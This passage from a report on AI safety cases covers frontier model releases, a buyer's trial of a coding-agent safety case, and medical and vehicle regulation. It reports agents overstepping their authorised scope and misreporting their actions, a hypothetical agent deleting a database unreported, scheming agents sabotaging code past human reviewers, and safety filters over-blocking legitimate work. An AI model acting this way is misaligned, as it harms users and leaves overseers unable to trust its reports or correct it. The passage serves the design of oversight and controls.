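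Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. A jailbreak rated critical can therefore drop to the lowest rating a few years later, once existing tools can do as much.

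This comparison with existing tools is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but risky as the basis for a safety case. If every developer compares its model with its competitors' latest models, the baseline rises with each release, and no safety case includes the combined harm that all the models make possible. OpenAI avoids this in one part of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical weapons. A fixed date like this is better for a claim about total risk.

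OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the first group with full access to its cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen that access as it saw how the model performed. Two days after the announcement, it released Astra broadly with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

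Releasing the agent to trusted defenders first can show how useful it is, how often the filters block honest work, and what mistakes the agent makes. A month without incidents among these selected users is still weak evidence about misuse by the public, because it doesn't show how well the filters resist criminals.

### OpenAI's rules and the release it cancelled

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. When it accepts the risk, it writes down its justification, as the EU code requires. It also treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a minimum.

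Releasing an agent to the public requires more tests than letting staff use it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI attacks the safeguards of its most advanced models with an automated system and publishes its evaluation results in a system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models. Staff review the alerts from internal use to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, investigators and AI agents search for misuse across accounts, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single account.

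Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

This process did stop a release in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex and could do more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting the actions it had taken. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest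 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The two failures were directly relevant to the model's purpose. The less a person supervises an agent, the more they rely on it to stay within its instructions and report its work honestly. If a coding agent deletes a database without permission and leaves this out of its report, the user may not find out until the backups have expired.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a sensible test because the developer has already seen the older one in real use, and the comparison doesn't require an exact estimate of either model's risk. But matching the predecessor is not enough for a model that will work with less supervision, since the same rate of overstepping can do more harm when nobody is watching.

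### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. The filters, monitoring and account bans on the developer's servers don't apply to those copies. A copy of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse them, but a user can undo that training by retraining the copy. If the estimated harm later rises, the developer can't restrict access or recall the copies.

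In the worked example, publishing the weights would reduce the extra time for attackers to roughly zero. The added harm would then be about $261 million a year instead of $29 million, and would continue as long as people used the copies. A claim about an open-weight model therefore has to cover years of use, including use with tools that don't exist yet.

A developer could argue that the model couldn't do serious harm even after skilled people had retrained it. A developer could also argue that society is prepared. For instance, better-protected computer systems would lower both an attacker's chance of success and the damage from an attack. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case but note that their calculation could include such improvements.

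Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It is unclear how well this works, partly because the same knowledge often has harmless uses. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over the predecessor.

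Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A score of 81% can't support an argument that the model is unable to help attackers. Even a much lower score would not be enough by itself, because someone could train the model on the missing material. The developer should try this training before release and report the resulting score.

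### The cost to defenders

Delays and filters also keep useful agents from people who would use them well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage over attackers, and that defenders should get advanced models now because this advantage may not last. OpenAI had made a similar point about Astra in August. If attackers will soon have comparable agents from elsewhere, delaying release by a month for a safety case gives defenders one less month to repair their systems with the agent's help.

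Fable 5's cautious filters can block legitimate work. They block penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users. The filter Anthropic added in June also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections may also "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026).

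Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 20,000 legitimate ones, a ratio of roughly 200 legitimate requests to each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented. It may well be worthwhile to block help with attacks on power stations, but probably not to block help with petty vandalism.

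Giving vetted defenders earlier and fuller access answers much of this objection. But a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies use may matter as much to security as a power company does, and is harder to vet. Developers should therefore report whom they turn away and how often their filters block legitimate work, as well as the attacks they stop.

A developer can also include the benefit to defenders when calculating the harm. In the worked example, defenders using the agent would have to cut every attacker's chance of success by about 60% for the protected release to add no harm overall, which is a lot to assume without evidence. But if selected defenders had the agent first and cut those chances by a quarter before the public release, the added harm would fall from $29 million to $17 million. To support that figure, the developer would need records of the flaws the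 defenders found and repaired, and evidence that attackers would otherwise have used those flaws.

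## Agents bought by another organisation: a worked case for a coding agent

An organisation that buys an agent has to argue that the agent is safe without having trained the model or seen most of the developer's tests. But it knows exactly what job it wants the agent to do, and it can change that job. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues published a trial of how such a buyer might make the argument. The buyer is RobotCorp, the imaginary robotics company from the earlier examples, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories.

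RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product code, because this would make development faster and cheaper. The company already has a safety case that it considers adequate for code written by people, so the task was to work out what new dangers the agent would bring. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on this for twelve weeks. They built the argument with Assurance 2.0, the method that requires writers to state their side-claims, and had support from a team leader and the researcher who had developed the method. They played both the experts who write the safety case and the manager who has to make a decision based on it.

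The top-level claim put the chance of unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000. Only a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million counted as unacceptable, so the claim did not cover a robot crippling a single worker. This made it weaker than RobotCorp's own safety rules, which required a very low risk of any physical harm to its employees and its customers' employees. A buyer should compare the claim with those rules before relying on it.

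### Why the developer's safety case did not transfer

The team chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published its safety case on scheming for that model. If the safety case had also held for customers, RobotCorp could have reused it and perhaps let the whole company use the agent. The team soon found objections it could not answer.

Google DeepMind's claim relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not be buying along with the model.

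The two companies were also concerned with different scales of harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had assumed a threshold of $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit, so an agent could cost RobotCorp $50 million without contradicting the developer's claim. The developer's case also covered only scheming, while RobotCorp was worried about ordinary mistakes as well. The tests supported the claim only weakly, even within Google.

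An inability argument that didn't depend on anyone's oversight would be useful to buyers because it would hold wherever they used the model. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such arguments will remain possible for the most capable models, citing the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Buyers could also rely on an argument that the model is aligned, but Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that has made one. For now, buyers of the most capable agents have to write their own control arguments. Some could avoid part of this work by choosing a weaker model, whose inability is easier to show, but it will probably make more ordinary mistakes.

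### Narrowing the job and redrawing the system

The team dropped general use and limited the agent to staff who develop product code, partly to stop RobotCorp's safety engineers from using it to build the company's safety tools.

Narrowing the use was not enough, because the team still had little evidence about the agent itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot provide sufficient assurance. The team therefore expanded the system it was assessing from the agent alone to include how RobotCorp develops software and learns from faults, as well as the robots and their surroundings. The argument could then draw on protections that work even if the agent is untrustworthy.

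| Part of the argument | What it claims | State at the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent cannot scheme well enough to sabotage the code | Taken from Google DeepMind's case; the team expected to remove it |
| Code oversight | Checks stop harmful code before it enters the product | Controls specified, evidence still to gather |
| Physical protection | Limits built into the robots prevent harm even if the code is bad | Claims written, no evidence yet |

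The oversight argument changed most. Google DeepMind had assumed that oversight good enough for human employees would be good enough for an AI. The team withdrew this assumption because nobody had quantified it or measured anything that could prove it wrong. The team instead assumed an opponent that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read everything the company has written. RobotCorp would therefore check every change rather than a sample, use checking systems that the agent cannot alter, and examine the agent's changes both individually and together.

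The team had collected ten objections to the oversight argument, and this redesign resolved four of them. All four were based on the concern that an agent might outwit a human reviewer, and the new argument no longer depends on the reviewer being cleverer than the agent.

The safety case depends on the share of harmful changes that the checks catch, and the team did not set a figure for that. A rough calculation shows what it might have to be. The allowance for harm from scheming is 1 in 40,000. Suppose the agent makes one harmful attempt in the three months, and the robots' physical protections fail to contain 1 harmful fault in 100. The checks can then miss no more than 1 attempt in 400. To show this, by the rule of three, RobotCorp would need to plant about 1,200 faults and catch them all. If the agent made ten attempts, the company would need to plant about 12,000. It would also need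 around 300 trials of the physical protections without a failure, and a reason to think that faults which get past the checks are no more likely than others to get past those protections.

Physical protections give less support to the financial part of the claim. A limit on a robot's force may keep it from hurting anyone, but RobotCorp might still have to recall every robot containing the faulty code, and a recall could easily cost more than $10 million.

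The team also gave its full allowance of 1 in 40,000 to harm that reaches people through the product code. That leaves nothing for harm the agent could do directly to RobotCorp's own systems, for example by diverting money from the finance system. The team acknowledged that it had not yet divided the allowance between the two.

### The doubts that remained

The team listed 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the inability argument that RobotCorp inherited, which is a good reason to remove that argument. Four concern oversight and three concern the structure of the whole case. Barrett and colleagues caution that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, and doesn't mean that the case will fail.

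**The 1 in 10,000 limit has no stated basis.** The team rated this as only a moderate problem, which seems too generous when the whole decision depended on the limit. The obvious starting point was RobotCorp's existing safety case for human-written code. Suppose that case accepts a 1 in 2,000 chance of the same harm every three months. An agent that added another 1 in 10,000 would raise the risk by a fifth, and the company could then discuss whether faster development was worth the extra risk to people near its robots.

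**The agent may act faster than people can respond.** The team rated this risk as high because a fast agent can do harm without hiding what it does. The team's main safeguard is to hold each change until it passes the checks, so a faster agent only makes the queue longer. If staff discover a problem after a change has gone in, they suspend the agent and withdraw everything it has contributed since the last version they verified. Suspending the agent doesn't fix robots that customers already own, so RobotCorp would have to audit every version it had shipped and possibly recall some robots. One team member was unsure whether this would work on a large scale.

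**The controls may share a weakness.** The team also rated this as high and left it unresolved. RobotCorp could measure how often the controls miss the same faults by testing each one on the same set of planted faults.

Engineers have no standard practice for examining an agent's whole history of changes for harm that no single change reveals. RobotCorp therefore can't look up what detection rate is normal or good, or defer to an expert who knows. The team rated this as moderate.

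Working with the agent for months may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can predict. For instance, engineers who rarely write code any more might become worse at spotting faults in it. The team rated this defeater as high and concluded that no evidence or argument could remove it. That is true of evidence gathered before deployment, but RobotCorp could repeat its planted-fault trial every quarter and cut back the agent's permissions if reviewers started to miss more faults.

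Under the current rule, RobotCorp retests the agent after every update. One team member noticed that an agent with a memory may also become more capable between updates, as it learns about the code and the reviewers, and this would not trigger a retest. The repeated trial would help with this gap too.

### From deploying to funding more work

Because so much evidence was missing, the team changed the decision for RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence that could justify deployment later. A mistake at this stage would waste money but injure nobody, and the company could stop the work at any time.

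This is a sensible way to use an unfinished safety case. The draft showed which evidence RobotCorp would need and where the argument might fail, and the team saved effort by dropping any line of argument once it met a serious objection. Real buyers could do the same before committing to expensive tests.

But even the smaller decision lacked support. The team had not compared the cost of the controls with the productivity that RobotCorp hoped to gain, or estimated how much time engineers would lose to false alarms. It also assumed that RobotCorp needed a coding agent, when training its engineers, outsourcing some work or buying better conventional tools might also have made it more productive. One participant worried that the company could face an endless series of similar decisions, approving a little more work each time without ever settling whether the agent is safe. Setting a budget and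 a date for giving up would prevent that.

The trial also left much untested. No agent wrote any code and nobody built the controls, so all the evidence for the new oversight argument is marked as still to be gathered. The team assigned misuse and mistakes, which account for three-quarters of the 1 in 10,000, to separate safety cases that it did not write. It designed tests of whether the decision-maker understood the case but did not run them. No second team tried the same problem with a different method. The trial therefore shows that people can apply this method to a buyer's problem, but not that it finds more dangers than an ordinary hazard analysis would.

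### What a component safety case should contain

Much of the team's difficulty came from lacking information that only the developer had. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply models with component safety cases, which state the conditions under which their claims hold, so that buyers can build on them. Suppliers of parts for factories, cars and railways already provide something similar.

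IEC 61508 is the main industrial standard for electronic safety systems. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the maker of a part knows how the part fails, but not what system it will go into, what conditions it will run under or how well it will be maintained. The buyer knows all of that but has not seen inside the part. The maker therefore has to supply a safety manual, and a part without one does not comply with the standard, even if it has a certificate. The standard doesn't require certificates, anyone can issue one, and the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case.

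The safety manuals surveyed in *Purchasers and integrators of safety components and products* (Myklebust and Stålhane, 2022) ran to between 100 and 200 pages. Under the standard, a manual should cover the part's exact configuration, the ways it can fail, faults the maker has not fixed, requirements it does not meet, and how much the buyer needs to know to install it properly. An AI developer's system card that gives test scores without conditions of use is more like the certificate than the manual.

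Another problem with car parts is that their makers often design them before knowing which car they will go into, just as AI developers often build models before knowing which products will use them. The maker writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker checks those assumptions when it installs the part. In one manual, for example, the chip company Microchip requires buyers to fulfil every listed assumption of use.

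Railways separate the safety case for a product from the safety case for using it in a particular place. The 2021 *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* from CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, lets an applicant refer to the product's safety case to avoid repeating work, but only the case for the specific project can support approval. Under the newest European standard for railway signalling, published in Britain as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), countries can accept each other's approvals of generic products but not of specific applications. The standard also has rules for general-purpose equipment that a supplier buys in for a signalling system, which is roughly the position of a language model inside a coding agent. Under the railway approach, RobotCorp would have to write its own safety case even if Google DeepMind's were perfect.

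Barrett and colleagues want component cases for AI to include conditions of use, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results detailed enough for a buyer to judge how strong its own controls must be. The division of duties below combines these with the most relevant items from safety manuals.

| Subject | What the developer should provide | What RobotCorp should do |
|---|---|---|
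| Version | The exact model and tools it tested, and notice before either changes | Run that version, and retest after a change |
| Conditions of use | Everything the claim depends on, such as review of all code before release | Show that it meets each condition, or stop relying on the claim |
| Failures | Known types of failure, with rates and numbers of trials for named kinds of task | Add them to its list of hazards and test the agent on its own code |
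| Ability to defeat oversight | Results from serious attempts to draw out the model's best performance | Design controls for an agent at least that capable |
| Unresolved doubts | Every defeater the developer knows of and has not answered | Decide whether its own controls deal with them |
| Incidents | Prompt warnings about serious failures elsewhere | Report its own, and suspend the agent if a warning applies |

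Conditions of use can shift the hardest work to the buyer. Myklebust and Stålhane describe manufacturers that handle a hazard with an instruction in the user manual when they could have designed the product better. An assessor may accept this even though it is unacceptable to the buyer. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a condition that a qualified engineer must understand every line of code before release. RobotCorp should work out how many engineers that would take before it signs the contract.

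A valve of a given design fails at a fairly steady rate, but a model's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do, so a single figure would mislead. Myklebust and Stålhane note that IEC 61508 makes an allowance for widespread use of standard microprocessors, because their makers follow strict procedures, test rigorously and have long experience with a lot of feedback from users. New chips without that record don't qualify. A model that its developer replaces after a few months is much more like a new chip, which weakens any argument from developers that use by millions of people is evidence enough.

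Developers also have reasons to hold back. A detailed account of how a model fails could help attackers, and a stated failure rate could expose the developer to lawsuits. Developers can address the first concern by giving customers the details in confidence. The second concern is weaker, because if the developer doesn't do this analysis, thousands of customers each have to attempt it with less information.

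At present, contracts may push responsibility the other way. A version of Google's cloud terms posted by the reseller Carahsoft forbids customers to use the services for "High Risk Activities". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, reported in October 2026 that Google had extended its restrictions to cover AI agents explicitly. A real RobotCorp would need to find out whether writing code for robots that work beside people counts as a high-risk activity. If it does, the company would have to negotiate different terms or choose another supplier, even with a good safety case.

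### What a small firm can reasonably do

The RobotCorp team did not finish its safety case in twelve weeks, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months. A small firm with no safety team can't write or review a case like these, so it should choose a job for the agent that needs much less evidence.

Suppose a company with twelve employees makes automatic gates, which can crush a person, and wants an agent to write all its software. The company could instead let the agent work on the customer app and the billing system. Its engineers would write the code that moves the gates, and the agent would have no access to it. Each gate would also keep a separate device that stops the motor when the gate meets resistance, whatever the software does.

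The remaining danger is that a faulty app sends the gate a bad command. The engineers can send the gate's controller many wrong, repeated and badly timed commands and check that it never moves the gate unsafely. They can then plant 30 faults in the app's code and see whether the usual reviewer finds them, which takes five hours at ten minutes a fault. If the reviewer finds all 30, they probably miss fewer than about 10% of such faults. A 10% miss rate would be far too high for code that moves the gate, but it may be good enough for an app whose faults do little harm and are easy to reverse.

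The safety case could fit on three or four pages covering the claim, the agent's permissions, the worst things that could happen, the test results, the remaining doubts and the events that would make the company switch the agent off. An engineer from outside the company should spend a day trying to prove it wrong. Two small firms could do this for each other without charge.

The company should also read the supplier's terms and ask for the information in the developer's column of the table. It may get few answers, since a firm of twelve has little bargaining power. Where it gets none, it is safest to assume that the agent will eventually do the worst thing its permissions allow. If the company could survive that and nobody would get hurt, it can go ahead without knowing much about the model. If someone could die and the only protection is an employee reading the code, the company should keep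 the agent away from that work.

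## Agents in medicine, transport and other regulated work

In medicine and transport, regulators help decide how much evidence an organisation needs before using an agent. They were judging safety long before AI agents existed, and much of what they require would be useful in other fields.

### Clinical safety cases in England

In England, both the maker of health software and the hospital or GP practice that uses it are supposed to have a safety case. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the two standards that require this, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for users, which date from 2009. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* The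 officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, the controls against each one and the risk that remains. The clinical safety case uses this analysis to argue that the system is safe to release.

Suppose a GP practice wants an agent to renew repeat prescriptions. One hazard is that it renews a drug for a patient whose kidneys can no longer cope with it. The maker might control this hazard by having the agent refuse unless it finds a recent kidney test. But the maker cannot know that the local laboratory files its results a week late, so the practice has to find that hazard itself.

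This arrangement is close to the component safety cases that Barrett and colleagues want from AI developers. The maker's safety case can serve every customer, but each organisation that deploys the product must also have its own safety case. According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a buyer has the right to see the maker's report, including any controls the maker has left to the buyer.

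Many NHS organisations do not comply with the clinical safety standards for digital health technology. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025. Where the organisations could give figures, 17.3% of their digital tools had both of the safety cases the standards call for, and 70.1% had neither. No central body monitors compliance. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, although Parliament has made it possible for future versions to bind them and their IT suppliers.

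NHS England admits that the standards do not adequately address AI, and its consultation on revising them ran until September 2026. Meanwhile, guidance tells GP practices to develop a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework for the AI products they want to use, according to Pulse. Few practices have the expertise to do this alone.

### Devices that change after approval

A safety case for an agent can go out of date whenever the model changes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI. A maker can include in its application a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and install them, and what effects they could have. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided that the device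 remains safe and effective. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of images.

An organisation that uses an agent could also agree in advance which changes only require repeating certain tests and which require a new safety case. This works only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. When a developer replaces the underlying model, its customers may not know what has changed.

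The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), device makers would have to evaluate the finished device, and the FDA wants advice on how these makers can detect and respond to model updates. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA information about a model, which device makers could cite in their applications. Developers are reluctant to tell every customer how a model fails, but they might be willing to tell the FDA.

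*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by how much the software does on its own and how bad the consequences of an error would be. The tests would loosely follow the training of doctors. A product would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and then be tested on real patients' data or in realistic consultations. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software makes decisions about real cases but nobody acts on those decisions.

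Shadow deployment would suit many agents outside medicine. For example, a company could compare the payments an agent would have made with the ones its staff made. The method is weaker for long tasks, because once the agent chooses a different step than the employee did, the records no longer show what the agent would have faced next.

The FDA has not decided what extra evidence agents need. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked the public whether agents' multi-step actions, use of outside tools and reduced human review call for more evaluation. The FDA also has little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

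The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past. A British commission recommended a similar approach in September 2026. New AI models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as their performance justified it, which the commission compared to a learner driver's L-plates, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The British government has yet to respond.

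### An agent that renews prescriptions

Utah is already trying a staged release. In January 2026 the state allowed an agent made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have prevented this, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

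The pilot reduces doctors' involvement in three phases, according to Healthesystems. In the first, doctors check renewals for 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. In the second, they check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the prescriptions have gone. The third relies on monthly reviews.

Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year, and a 1.2% rate among 20,000 patients would mean 240 dangerous renewals. The first 250 patients also average only about 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs, so doctors might never see the agent handle some of the drugs. Fortune (2026) instead reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. That would be much better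 evidence, because a mistake specific to one category would have 250 chances to appear.

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors may have disagreed with some of the other 9% only out of caution, so a safety case would need to report how many of those renewals could have harmed the patient. It would also need to report how often two doctors disagree about the same request, because without that figure nobody can tell whether 91% is good. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

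Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to object (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Under the English standards, a senior clinician would have been responsible for the safety work from the start.

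### Trials with patients and clinicians

Researchers have tested other clinical agents more formally. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Participants who used an agent were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used the chatbot.

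This is good evidence that the agents were more helpful than the chatbot, but weaker evidence of safety, because the comparison was with another AI system. Participants also answered the survey right after the conversation, before anyone could know how the appointment went.

*From Days to Minutes* (2026) tests Sentinel, an agent that judges how urgently a clinician should look at readings from patients' home monitors. The researchers compared it with simple rules on 500 readings from 340 patients, and separately with six clinicians, three of whom reviewed each sample. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming lacked a human comparison this direct. Sentinel recognised 97.5% of emergencies, more than any individual clinician did. But the researchers used old records, and the clinicians saw prepared summaries, so the clinicians might do better in their normal work.

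Live trials must protect patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients discussed their symptoms with Google's AMIE system up to five days before an urgent care visit. A doctor watched every conversation live to keep the patient safe, and afterwards recorded any interruption and the reason for it. Companies could monitor conversations and record interruptions in the same way when they first let an agent deal with customers, since each interruption protects a customer and adds to the record of failures.

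Even a large trial can miss rare harm. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a Chinese hospital trial that randomly assigned 8,240 patients to ordinary care or care from doctors assisted by an AI system. If one patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm in ordinary care, that half of the trial should have about four cases, and eight in the AI half could easily be due to chance. The trial also tested the AI only as an aid to doctors, so it could not justify using the AI without a doctor.

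### Driverless vehicles

Of the systems for which companies have completed safety cases, driverless vehicles are the most similar to AI agents. The developer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which the vehicle may drive itself. When Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries in spring 2025, its trucks drove only between Dallas and Houston.

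Aurora's published safety case framework begins with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It divides this into five claims, most of which have an equivalent for an agent that does office work.

| Aurora's claim | What it means for a truck | Equivalent for a payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | It drives safely when everything works | It calculates pay correctly on ordinary days |
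| Fail-safe | It stays safe when a part fails | It stops without half-finishing a pay run if it loses its connection |
| Continuously improving | The company finds and fixes safety problems | Staff investigate every wrong payment |
| Resilient | It copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | It ignores instructions hidden in a fault report |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is fit to run the system | Managers let staff halt the agent without penalty |

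UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It has long lists of hazards and mistakes that the writer must consider, which makes the writer less likely to forget a hazard, but it sets no pass mark or minimum number of miles. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims remain true in use. If the case claims that a truck detects stopped vehicles in time, one indicator could be how often it brakes late. For an agent whose safety depends on human approval, a company could count approvals given in less time than it takes to read the request.

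Crash records allow a direct comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is far stronger evidence than any developer has published for a general-purpose agent. But the distance was too short to compare death rates, because human drivers in the United States would cause less than one death on average over that many miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that vehicles would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

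A good average can also hide a repeated mistake. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, a fault that the whole fleet shared. A company should look for patterns in its agents' errors even if the agents make fewer errors than people.

Developers usually remove human supervision in stages. Aurora's trucks covered about three million miles with a person ready to take over before any truck drove without a person on board. Within weeks of the driverless launch, the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it maintained that its safety case showed the observer was unnecessary. An organisation that stops human review of an agent should keep people trained and available to resume reviewing.

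### The University of York's methods

Engineers at the University of York have published two methods for building the arguments such systems need. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, covers components that learn from data. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

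The method works backwards from a hazard, such as a self-driving car hitting someone on a crossing. Engineers work out how far away the car must detect a pedestrian to stop in time, and turn this into a requirement for the vision system's accuracy at that distance. They then need training and test images that cover darkness, rain, wheelchairs and children. A test score therefore has a stated connection to the harm, which many AI evaluations lack.

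A buyer of a general-purpose agent cannot follow all of AMLAS because the developer controls the data and training. Even the developer would struggle with the requirements stage, since it does not know what jobs its customers will give the agent. The buyer can still write requirements for the job it wants done and check whether the agent meets them.

York's second method, *Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments* (SACE, 2022), covers the whole system and its surroundings. One of its eight stages deals with what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. A driverless car in sudden fog can slow down and pull over. An agent needs an equivalent, such as undoing its last change and handing the task to a person. It also has to notice that it has left its intended conditions, which is harder when they are defined by the type of request than by the weather.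 A fixed list of permitted actions is more reliable for this than the agent's own judgement.

### Infrastructure and defence

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The principles cover both AI agents and older forms of machine learning. The agencies want operators to confirm that AI is a better choice than existing tools, test it away from live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions and have a way to run the plant safely if the AI fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

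For a water company, the additional evidence might be a drill in which staff switch off the agent without warning and run the pumps by hand. The company could also let the agent read a copy of the plant's data without connecting it to the controls. The company would then need much less evidence about the agent's behaviour, though it would still have to show that operators do not follow bad advice.

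The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. If a system's behaviour changes through learning, it must be tested again. That rule would close the gap in RobotCorp's plan for agents that learn between updates.

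### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and running critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

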